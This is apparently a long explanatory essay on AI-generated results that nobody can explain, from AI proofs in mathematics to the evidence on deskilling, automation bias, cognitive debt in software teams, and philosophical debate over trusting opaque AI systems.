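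Reading Alpöge's proof at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take about 16 years. Mathematicians will presumably study the main ideas instead of every line, but they have to find those ideas first. Four days after the release, Williams (2026) wrote in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof was so long and rough that nobody could say whether it contained ideas that would help elsewhere. Mathematicians are also working through a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, they may learn why the hypothesis is true without ever understanding Alpöge's proof.

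Mathematicians can already explain a weaker theorem, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which AI proved earlier in the fall. It rules out zeros only in a strip near the edge of the region where they could occur. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had explained that proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. Alpöge's theorem includes the weaker one, so mathematicians now know more about the zeros than they can explain.

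### What happened to results that assumed these hypotheses?

For decades, mathematicians had proved theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis, in hundreds of papers and books. Once Alpöge's proof passed its checks, they could drop the words "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" from those theorems without understanding the proof.

The ETH refutation had the opposite effect. Theorems that assume ETH are still correct, but they no longer give a reason to think that a problem is hard. The problem may still be hard, as Computational Complexity stresses. For example, ETH implied that no method could find *k* mutually connected points in a network much faster than the obvious one. The refutation removes that argument but doesn't supply a faster method.

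The new algorithm also doesn't help with every problem related to 3-SAT. Researchers can translate the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, into 3-SAT, but the translation adds so many variables that the speedup is lost. The best known algorithm still takes roughly 2ⁿ steps for *n* cities.

Some results remain more useful than others when an assumption fails. Computational Complexity also describes 15 to 20 problems that researchers have linked to 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers that add up to zero. The links run both ways, so either all of these problems have substantially faster algorithms or none does. Researchers can use that knowledge whichever is true.

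The practical effect on 3-SAT is probably nil. ETH says that the running time must grow like 2 to the power of a constant times *n*. OpenAI's algorithm in effect multiplies that exponent by

log log *n* / √(log *n*)

This factor shrinks toward zero, which is enough to refute ETH, but extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring constants, it is still about 0.97 for a million variables. It falls to one half only at 2²⁵⁶ variables, or roughly 10⁷⁷. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that existing 3-SAT software uses.

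Although Lean had established only that ETH was false, people could work all this out within days because they understood what ETH had supported and how the new algorithm worked.

### What do mathematicians disagree about?

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorses, appeared on June 2, 2026, before most of these results. It lists values that mathematicians share. One is that a proof should give both certainty and an understanding of why its conclusion is true. Another is that people should be able, in principle, to understand an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment. The declaration warns that AI can produce convincing but wrong arguments, and that formal proofs carry a similar risk when someone translates between human concepts and code.

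Three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the top prizes in mathematics, issued a sharper statement. Tao (2026) published it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, and it had more than 7,000 signatures within a week. *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (Yicai), summarizes the medalists' main argument. Famous open problems were useful because solving one usually required a new idea, which other people then simplified until students could learn it. AI companies now treat the number of solved problems as a score. The medalists fear that producing true-or-false answers without that later work could destroy the conditions in which new ideas grow.

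Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that understanding is the point but thinks the objection "will not age well." In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he argues that standards of understanding and proof have changed many times. The classification of finite simple groups was already too much for any one person to fully absorb, and he expects that a "village of mathematicians" may have to interpret AI proofs in the same way.

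The comparison only partly supports Nguyen. Different people understood different pieces of the classification, and Aschbacher and Smith could draw on their knowledge when they repaired the gap. No such group yet exists for the Riemann proof. Terence Tao, one of the medalists, noted that there is at least a human author to consult, but Alpöge's attempt at an explanation was unreadable.

Mathematicians also disagree about whether Alpöge should have waited. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release the proof without fully understanding it, Romero reports, and Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal said that a readable account should have come first. The Fields medalist James Maynard was more hopeful, saying the proof could be among the greatest results in mathematics once people properly understand it. Waiting probably wouldn't have helped much, since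 thousands of people, rather than one, can now search for the ideas. The case for waiting is stronger if early announcements leave nobody with much reason to write the explanation. Thurston's experience with foliations suggests that this can happen.

Some people care most about correctness. Hales proved a 400-year-old conjecture about stacking spheres, then helped write a formal proof of it, which took about 20 work-years. He says he values the "unparalleled reliability" of mathematics, and reports that one new project aims to translate all known mathematics into code.

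*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports that goal but warns that a rushed effort would probably do lasting damage. Rushed definitions are one risk. If a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, people could trust the statement it proved because experts have already vetted every definition in it. But if AI systems write most new definitions, and other AI systems use them to state new theorems, people will have to read more and more code to learn what a theorem means, even when they have no doubt that its proof is valid.

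## Do people who rely on AI get worse at checking it?

Working out what a theorem means from thousands of lines of definitions is a skill people learn through practice, and AI systems now do much of the work that used to provide that practice. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece from July 2026, argues that a better AI system can weaken human oversight because people hand it more of the work and so have less first-hand experience to draw on when it makes a mistake.

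The claim that relying on AI makes people worse at checking it is about skill, and it differs from the claim that unexplained results make a field worse at judging new ones. A student who has a chatbot do fractions gets less practice, even though fractions are well understood. A laboratory that tests every AI-designed antibiotic by hand keeps its skills but may still not know why any of the drugs work. Nearly all the evidence so far is about people like the student. It matters for unexplained results only indirectly, because people who can't examine a result are unlikely to find an explanation for it.

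### Learning with AI help

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

According to Anthropic, whose fellows program supported the study, the programmers with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and those without averaged 67 percent. The paper's figures imply a slightly smaller gap of about 15 percentage points (4.15 points on a 27-point quiz). The programmers with AI didn't finish significantly faster.

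The gap was largest on the debugging questions, in which people had to work out what was wrong with a piece of code. This is the part of the quiz closest to checking an AI system's work. During the tasks, the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and the typical programmer with AI ran into one, so the programmers without AI probably learned to debug because they had to.

People used the assistant in very different ways:

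| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
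| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The four people who left the checking to the AI scored lowest and took longest. But they chose that approach themselves, perhaps because they were already struggling, and four people are too few to show much. The study also measured what people failed to learn in about an hour, not whether they lost a skill they already had.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger trials, with 1,222 people in all. In one, people worked on 12 fraction problems, and some had GPT-5 to help. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. The AI group solved 57 percent of these and the control group 74 percent.

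Much of that gap may come from how the researchers decided whom to count. They dropped people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 with AI, who could get their answers from the assistant. The AI group therefore probably kept more people who were bad at fractions. When the team repeated the trial and decided whom to count using a test given beforehand, the gap shrank to 71 percent against 77.

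In the repeat trial, people who said they had mostly asked the assistant for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, and those who said they had asked for hints solved 76 percent. The 37 who said they hadn't used the assistant solved 89 percent, well above the control group, which had also worked without it. So people who ignore an assistant may already be better at fractions or more determined, and the low score among those who asked for answers may be partly due to less skill or determination.

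*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern over a longer period in a trial with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Some students practiced math with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that used teachers' input to give hints, and the rest without AI (Knowledge at Wharton). KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17 percent lower on the test afterward. Students with the hint version solved 127 percent more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those without AI.

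A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both chatbots worked very well. The hints at least did no harm, perhaps because students still had to work out the answers themselves, as the grandmasters did when they tried each of AlphaZero's puzzles before seeing its answer.

Nobody knows yet whether these effects add up to a loss of skill across a whole profession. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why this is hard to measure. Experimenters can test what people can do without AI, but not on the scale that people now use it. Usage records cover that scale but only show what people produce with AI, not what they learn.

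Two programmers can submit equally good AI-assisted work when only one of them has learned anything. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, tried to get around this problem using the practice records of 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. The results suggest that contests which ban AI and watch entrants in person tend to admit programmers who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it to replace practice. If that's right, organizers can tell the two groups apart, but only by testing them without AI.

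### Do experienced doctors lose their skill?

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four centers in Poland. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of their patients in the three months before the centers introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without AI in the three months after. Because the study compared two periods, a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop.

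*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of patients before they had AI and in 27.2 percent after they stopped using it. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the team found no lasting change in either group.

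Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when their unaided results fell, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. It may also matter that the experienced Norwegian doctors had little reason to start depending on AI, since it never helped them. They found polyps in 26.7 percent of patients while using it.

The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, because a modest loss of skill, perhaps a 15 or 20 percent drop in the odds of detection, would fit both. In the Polish study, exposure to AI multiplied the odds of finding an adenoma by 0.69, with a margin of error from 0.53 to 0.89. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the corresponding figure for polyps was 0.93, with a margin from 0.76 to 1.12.

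Doctors who learn with AI from the beginning may even benefit. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees taught with AI later did better on their own than trainees taught without it, but the study compared only six doctors.

Even if the Polish decline is real, patients might benefit overall. Sánchez cites a trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 percent, a gain larger than the Polish decline. A hospital could reasonably accept such a decline if its AI is always running and its doctors still catch what the AI misses.

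### Following wrong advice

Doctors often don't catch what the AI misses, even when they still have the skill to. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. Working without it, they typically found 71 percent of the cancers that the AI had missed, compared with 39 percent when they used it.

Automation bias is the tendency to go along with an automated system and overlook evidence against it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested it with 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms after seeing what they believed was an AI system's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced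 radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 percent to 46 percent.

The AI in that experiment was fake and was wrong far more often than a real product would be, so the size of the effect in a clinic is unknown. Readers might learn to distrust a system that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and they might be even less alert to an error that occurs once in a thousand.

Warning people may not be enough. In another trial, 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, and wrong advice from a language model still made their reasoning worse. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. People also follow bad advice from other people. The same wrong advice did about as much damage when researchers told doctors that it came from a human expert.

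Doctors can also fail to use correct advice. In a trial of 50 doctors working on six written cases, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Sánchez suggests that checking a marked spot on an image takes a quick look, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The trial didn't test this, but if it's correct, unexplained results are about the hardest to check, because nobody has any reasoning to examine.

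The most cited survey on this subject is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. Lee and colleagues (2025), at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, asked 319 knowledge workers how they used AI in their jobs. According to the summary in *Epistemological Debt*, people with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in themselves reported more. The survey relied on people's own accounts of their effort and did not test their ability. It can also be sensible to think less hard about a task that the AI does well.

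*Epistemological Debt* proposes distinguishing inattention from missing knowledge by telling the person to check again. Someone who then finds the error already had the knowledge to do so.

### Illusions of understanding

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, worry that scientists won't notice what they don't understand. Scientists whose model predicts something accurately may believe they can explain it. They may also think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools, or treat a tool as neutral when it reflects its training data and its developers' choices.

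They compare the result to a monoculture, a farm that grows a single crop efficiently until one pest destroys it. They argue that if a whole field relies on models built to predict rather than explain, its scientists will find it much harder to locate an error, or even to notice one.

Messeri and Crockett cite an experiment in which people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well then said they understood it better themselves, although nobody had explained it to them. An unexplained result might be safer in this respect, because there are no experts whose understanding people could mistake for their own. A statement that the mechanism is unknown, like the one on modafinil's label, could therefore be useful, though less so if people assumed that the AI system understood the result.

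Later evidence on whether people notice the gap is mixed. In 2025 Becker and colleagues, at the evaluation group METR, found that experienced programmers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. That shows misplaced confidence about speed, not about understanding. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study were more realistic. Those with AI reported learning less than the others, and some said afterward that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. However, they had just taken a quiz that exposed those gaps.

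The evidence for the monoculture is better. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 41 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published roughly three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics in AI-assisted research was about 5 percent narrower, and scientists engaged less with one another's work. Hao and colleagues think AI draws people toward areas that already have plenty of data.

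Five percent is not a lot. Scientists also chose for themselves whether to use AI, so popular topics may have attracted AI users for other reasons. Much of the AI in those papers was older machine learning, not today's agents. We also can't tell from the data whether scientists noticed the narrowing. A researcher who knowingly picks a topic with good data isn't being misled, but the field ends up just as narrow.

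### Code that nobody on the team understands

Software teams are the closest observed case of a group ceasing to understand something it depends on. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by working programmers, about how this happens. They point out that programmers have always used code they didn't fully understand, but that this becomes a problem when nobody else on the team understands it either.

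One programmer writes that a ten-minute fix turns into "a four-hour forensic investigation" when no one understands the system. Others say they approve changes they haven't fully read, or that engineers avoid parts of a program they no longer trust. New employees take longer to settle in because their colleagues can't always explain why the code is the way it is.

These accounts are believable, but they can't show how common the problem is, and Tavantzis and colleagues don't try to estimate that. They searched for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding," so they were bound to find people who thought the problem was real. Margaret-Anne Storey, one of the coauthors, also wrote the post that popularized "cognitive debt." They do cite a controlled study by Alakmeh and colleagues, in which people steered by AI completed their tasks but were worse at explaining what they had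 done or applying it elsewhere.

A team can lose its understanding of a system even if every member's skill stays intact. *Epistemological Debt* gives the made-up example of an engineer who designed the part of a payment service that retries failed charges. Over six months she approves a series of AI-written changes that all pass their tests. Customers then start seeing duplicate charges. She understands the old system as well as ever, so she goes straight to the check she built to prevent them. But the check is working perfectly, and the fault is in one of the AI-written changes, which made each retry look like a new payment.

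In science, the equivalent would be a biologist who knows the older drugs thoroughly and expects a new, unexplained one to fail in the same ways. Practicing old skills wouldn't help much with that, and having experts train newcomers wouldn't either if the experts' knowledge is also out of date.

Real failures seldom reveal how much the people involved understood. Amazon made an AI coding tool its recommended option in November 2025, and its shopping site went down for about six hours the following March. Press reports linked AI to several of the company's incidents around that time. Amazon replied that only one of the March incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. *Epistemological Debt* acknowledges that the engineer may have lacked understanding or time, or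 that the outdated wiki may have been the only problem.

Lost understanding is also easier to recover in software than in most of science. A team that no longer understands its program can read the code, even if that takes a long time, but biologists can't tell how a drug works just by examining the molecule.

### A direct test of unexplained results

None of these studies compares people who know why earlier results hold with people who know only that they hold. The wheel experiment in Lille came close, but few of the students who were given a written theory got a complete one.

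A better test could use an invented science, such as a simulated chemistry whose laws only the researchers know. Groups of five people would work in it for several weeks. An AI system would give every group the same true results, and the members would use them to carry out the same experiments themselves. A third of the groups would get correct explanations of the results, a third would get none, and a third would get plausible but wrong ones, like the Royal Navy's belief that acidity prevented scurvy. Since every group would get the same practice, any difference would come from the explanations.

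Each group would then judge 40 new claims, half of them false, with enough time to test only ten. Without that limit, people could test every claim and wouldn't need to know why any of them was true, but no real field has the time or money for that. The experimenters would count the false claims each group rejected and also the true ones, since a group that rejected everything would catch every error. They would then tell the groups to look again, to find out whether any of the misses were due only to inattention.

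The number of groups needed depends on how much they vary. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of *δ* between two kinds of group, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of groups of each kind is about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*σ*/*δ*)²

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the groups' scores. If *σ* is 10 percentage points, detecting a difference of 10 points takes 16 groups of each kind, or 240 people in all. A difference of 5 points takes 63 of each kind, or 945 people, which is still fewer than Brinkmann's team recruited for its experiment on learning from machines.

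If groups given no explanations rejected false claims as well as groups given correct explanations, that would be strong evidence that unexplained results don't weaken people's judgment. If only the groups given wrong explanations did badly, wrong explanations would be a greater risk to fields than missing ones.

An invented science can't reproduce decades of accumulated results, so researchers would also need to study real organizations. *Epistemological Debt* outlines such a study for software, but nobody has run the study yet. Researchers would first test which parts of a program its maintainers can explain without AI. They would then wait for failures and compare how long the maintainers take to find the causes, allowing for staff turnover and the program's complexity. If missing understanding is the problem, maintainers should notice failures in the parts they couldn't explain as quickly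 as failures elsewhere, but take longer to diagnose them.

Laboratories could do the same with the results they rely on. They would have to record, before anything goes wrong, who can explain each result, because once people have found the cause of a failure, it's hard to tell what they understood beforehand.

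## Is it enough that a result is reliable?

A laboratory director might see little point in recording who can explain each result, as long as the results keep holding up. Scientists already rely on instruments and other people's work that they don't understand, and science has done very well. If that kind of reliance is safe, unexplained results from AI may need only good testing.

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) gives an extreme example, a physics paper with 99 authors that measured how often high-energy light produces particles containing charm quarks. Physicists spent about 50 person-years on the equipment and another 50 collecting the data. They went through some 2.5 million photographs, measured 300,000 interesting events, and found 47 that showed charmed particles. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. All 99 were experimentalists,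 so none of them could have made the changes to theory that the result might require.

Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it. He also thinks it is sometimes irrational to think for yourself, because someone who can't judge the evidence does better to defer to someone who can. But he insists that a chain of people relying on each other "must end with someone who possesses the necessary evidence."

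An unexplained result can meet that condition. Doctors who prescribe modafinil rely on regulators, who rely on the people who ran the trials. Those people have evidence that the drug works, and Hardwig doesn't require them to know why. This is a strong argument for relying on tests alone.

Hardwig also observes, less helpfully for that side, that experts don't have to worry much about a colleague's bias or dishonesty, because they can examine the colleague's arguments. Laypeople can't, so they have to judge the source. If nobody can follow the reasons for a result, experts are in much the same position as laypeople.

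### Does opaque AI change anything?

Humphreys (2008) argues in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* that computational methods "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise." When 99 physicists divide up an experiment, somebody understands each part, but even a group of people can't follow every step of a large simulation. Humphreys calls such a process essentially opaque because human limits prevent us from ever fully understanding it.

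Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that scientists can reasonably trust an instrument they don't understand because somebody else understands it and takes responsibility for it. If a neural network is opaque even to its developers, no such person exists.

Ortmann (2025) replies in *Of opaque oracles* that nobody has to understand the network as long as someone has shown by testing that it is reliable for a particular purpose, and other scientists can trust the people who tested it. Robertson (2025) similarly argues in *AI, Trust and Reliability* that a sound record of success can justify trusting AI that nobody can explain.

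Ortmann's example, AlphaFold 2, is a very good one. It made its name in CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. Entrants predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have measured but not yet published, and assessors score the predictions without knowing whose they are. The assessors could score AlphaFold's predictions without knowing how it worked, but they relied on laboratories being able to measure the proteins.

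Ortmann seems right about AlphaFold. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) goes further and argues that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge even when nobody has tested a particular prediction. Song (2026) adds the useful qualification that AlphaFold's predictions are reliable because of how they fit in with other scientific work and with the communities that do it. On that view, people can't establish a system's reliability once and then let the surrounding field decline. Many AI results also have no equivalent of CASP, which tests predictions against answers that are known but withheld. Nobody has such answers for the long-term effects of a new drug, for example.

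Duede, who later wrote *After science* with Evans, defends opaque AI on narrower grounds. He argues that a network's opacity is harmless if the network only suggests an idea that people then justify in some other way. In one of his examples, mathematicians suspected a link between a knot's geometry and its signature, a number that comes from algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78 percent of the time. They worked out which three measurements mattered most, guessed a formula, used a computer to find counterexamples, and corrected the formula. They then proved the corrected version without the network.

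Duede's other example is predicting where earthquake aftershocks occur. The best theory scored 0.583 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, while a neural network scored 0.85. Geophysicists compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three measures of stress in the rock accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's score with a model that had only two adjustable numbers, while the network had more than 13,000. The network was useful mainly because it showed that a better rule existed.

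In both cases, people ended up with something they could explain. Duede therefore gives a good defense of opaque methods, but not of results that stay unexplained. He also accepts that opacity is a problem when people treat the network's output as the finding. The antibiotic halicin fits his argument well because laboratory tests replaced the network's prediction, but an AlphaFold structure does not fit it when a chemist uses the structure without measuring the protein.

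### Are people still in control?

Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, answers Humphreys more directly. For Ratti, scientists control a tool to the extent that they can tell whether it meets their field's standards (tracking) and can say how it produced its result (tracing). Biologists can do both with PCR, the standard method for copying DNA, because they can check each step against known benchmarks, but they may be able to do neither with a neural network.

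Ratti argues that this loss of control matters only for some purposes. A biologist who wants to know how a cancer develops will get little help from a model that combines a huge number of features in ways nobody can interpret. But one who only wants to sort tumors into types can check the model's groups against clinical and laboratory measurements, without knowing how the model formed them.

Ratti also points out that people decide what data to use and which errors count most. Take a system that detects tumors. Its precision, *P*, is the share of its reported tumors that are real, and its recall, *R*, is the share of real tumors that it reports. A common score combines them:

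*F* = (1 + *β*²)*PR* / (*β*²*P* + *R*)

A larger *β* gives more weight to recall. Suppose one system has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, and another has the reverse. With *β* = 0.5, the first scores 0.82 and the second 0.64. With *β* = 2, the scores swap. Someone has to decide whether a missed tumor is worse than a false alarm before anyone can say which system is more reliable.

The point about purposes is sound, but on that view people still lose control when they want an explanation. The point about choices shows that people control how they build and grade a system, but they can have that control without knowing whether a particular answer is right. AI is also taking over some of these choices. Ratti notes that networks increasingly construct their own features from raw data, a job that people who knew the subject used to do.

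Ratti also concedes that machine learning is better at prediction than at explanation, so a field that adopts it will tend to favor questions that call for prediction. Cancer biologists could gradually stop asking how tumors develop without ever deciding to stop. Humphreys may have exaggerated how much control people have already lost, but this shift could cause them to lose more.

### Is losing understanding normal?

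Heidari and Mohseni consider three versions of the claim that AI changes nothing important. The simplest is that scientists have always depended on other people's understanding. They answer that other scientists can question a human expert and hold the expert accountable, whereas possibly nobody understands an AI system's output. They reply to Ortmann that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but that science also aims at understanding.

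That reply concedes most of Ortmann's position. A funder who cares only whether drugs work has little reason to be persuaded by it. Heidari and Mohseni's practical argument is stronger. They argue that people need understanding to notice when a system fails. Whether this argument succeeds depends on how well testing can detect failures without understanding.

Another objection is that AI systems that can propose, explain and criticize claims could count as members of the scientific community, so their understanding might count as part of the community's. Heidari and Mohseni reply that science serves human ends, so understanding that stays inside a machine is not enough. They add that current AI systems stake no reputation on their claims and that nobody can sanction them as scientists sanction each other. They accept that this could change, since communities have extended membership before.

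The first part of that reply is nearly true by definition, because they defined the goal as human understanding. Their stronger reason is that people need an independent check on AI systems until they can confirm the systems' reliability and aims without relying on AI. Similarly, a company doesn't let its bookkeeper audit the books, however good the bookkeeper is. They concede that this reason would be weaker if someone solved alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) and could verify the solution.

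The last objection is that science loses understanding all the time. Heidari and Mohseni reply that the understanding usually passed to other people, but lithium and ether weaken this reply because doctors used both when nobody knew how they worked. Heidari and Mohseni's stronger reply is that earlier tools automated single steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can take over the judging too.

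Heidari and Mohseni use the four-color theorem as an example. Mathematicians came to accept its computer proof partly because people had designed the strategy and could understand both the strategy and the program that checked the cases. When Alpöge released the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, people understood the proof checker but not the proof's strategy. The Lean and Mathlib communities still certified the proof the next day. So people don't need to understand a result if they understand a good enough check of it, but few fields have a check as good as Lean's.

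Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) argues that answers are fragile without steps that people can examine, and that at the frontier of research someone very skilled has to check the answers. How much that person has to understand depends on the kind of check.

### What does a perfect record show?

Koskinen discusses Juan Durán and Nico Formanek's proposal for deciding when to rely on an opaque computation. They list four sources of evidence: validating the program, checking whether its results hold when the assumptions change, its history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Expert knowledge depends on people understanding something about the subject.

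A history with no failures is the easiest to overrate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, wanted surgeons to remember a simple rule when they read that an operation had caused no complications. If each case fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that leaves at least a 5 percent chance of such a clean record is

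*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and gives the rule of three its name. With no failures in 300 trials, people can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. That could still mean up to about 100 failures if a field used the system 10,000 times. One failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent.

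The rule requires independent trials and a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* points out. Tests of AI systems can easily break both conditions. Suppose the 300 trials were 300 proteins from 30 families, and the system tends to get a whole family right or wrong. The test then has closer to 30 independent trials, and the limit rises from 1 percent to about 9.5 percent.

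New kinds of cases are a bigger problem. Suppose a tenth of the cases the system meets in use are unlike anything in the tests. The tests don't show how often it fails on those cases, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 10.9 percent (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100).

People also have to know which cases are new. The Basel team's altered versions of the protein CDK2 were 96 percent identical to the original, so anyone relying on a similarity score would have taken them for familiar cases. A chemist could see that they were a new kind of case, because all the changes were in the binding site.

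Knowledge of the subject can also reduce the testing people need. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all the available information when no failures have occurred, instead of pretending to know nothing. For example, suppose a new machine part is either sound or has a hidden flaw that makes it fail one test in ten. An engineer who understands the design puts the chance of a flaw at 10 percent, and a colleague who doesn't understand it puts the chance at 50 percent. After they see the part pass 20 tests, the engineer should put the chance at about 1.3 percent and the colleague at about 10.8 percent. The colleague would need to see the part pass 21 more tests to be as confident as the engineer.

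In this example, an explanation is worth 21 tests. That matters little if a test takes a second, but a lot if it takes a month. The benefit also depends on the explanation being right. An engineer who is as wrong about the design as the Royal Navy was about acidity will stop testing too soon.

### What do the usual checks miss?

Outside mathematics, people mostly establish reliability in four ways.

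| Check | What people must understand to run it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Which conditions to keep and which to vary | Mistakes built into the method |
| Prospective trial | Which outcomes matter, for whom and for how long | Rare or slow harms, and harms to people unlike those in the trial |
| Agreement between AI models | How far the models' training and past errors overlap | Errors that the models share |
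| Predictions checked later | How to measure the answer without relying on the prediction | Errors in predictions that nobody follows up |

Replication works best when the second team does something differently. If another laboratory had repeated the A-Lab's recipes and used the same software to read the X-ray patterns, it would probably have "confirmed" most of the 41 new materials. Palgrave, Schoop and their colleagues found the errors because they knew what patterns to expect and reinterpreted the data themselves.

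A prospective trial, in which researchers choose the patients and the measure of success in advance, needs less theory than the other checks. If chance decides who gets a treatment, the groups should be similar on average, even in ways that nobody has thought of. Trials can also correct a mistaken explanation. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such beats can lead to sudden death. A large trial then found that 63 of 755 patients on either of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. This is good evidence for the view that reliability matters more than explanation.

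But trials easily miss rare harms. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives it to 300 patients has a 74 percent chance of including no such case. Researchers would need about 3,000 patients for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

Seeing a case may not reveal a side effect if the same thing also happens to people who don't take the drug. INHN, a network that studies the history of psychiatric drugs, warns that a trial can fail to show that a drug causes a side effect unless it has enough patients for at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect (80 percent power). If 1 percent of patients would have a heart attack during a trial anyway, and the drug doubles this to 2 percent, the trial would need roughly 2,300 patients in each group by the usual formula. People who know a drug's mechanism may be able to guess which harms to look for, although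 those who knew aspirin's mechanism didn't guess its link to Reye's syndrome.

Agreement between AI models is the cheapest check, and also the easiest to misread. Suppose two models each answer yes-or-no questions with 90 percent accuracy. How much their agreement is worth depends on how many of their errors they share:

| Errors the models share | How often they agree | How often they are wrong when they agree |
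|---|---|---|
| No more than chance | 82% | 1.2% |
| Half | 90% | 5.6% |
| All | 100% | 10% |

The more errors the models share, the more often they agree and the weaker their agreement is as evidence that a result is correct. Adding more models won't help if they all make the same mistakes.

Koskinen describes a case of different models making the same error. Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small, round, colorful picture that people can print and put next to other objects. Many different image classifiers then labeled the scene a toaster, whatever else was in it, though to a person the picture is a jumble of colors. The example shows that different models can share a weakness, but not how often they share errors in ordinary use, because the researchers made the picture to fool classifiers.

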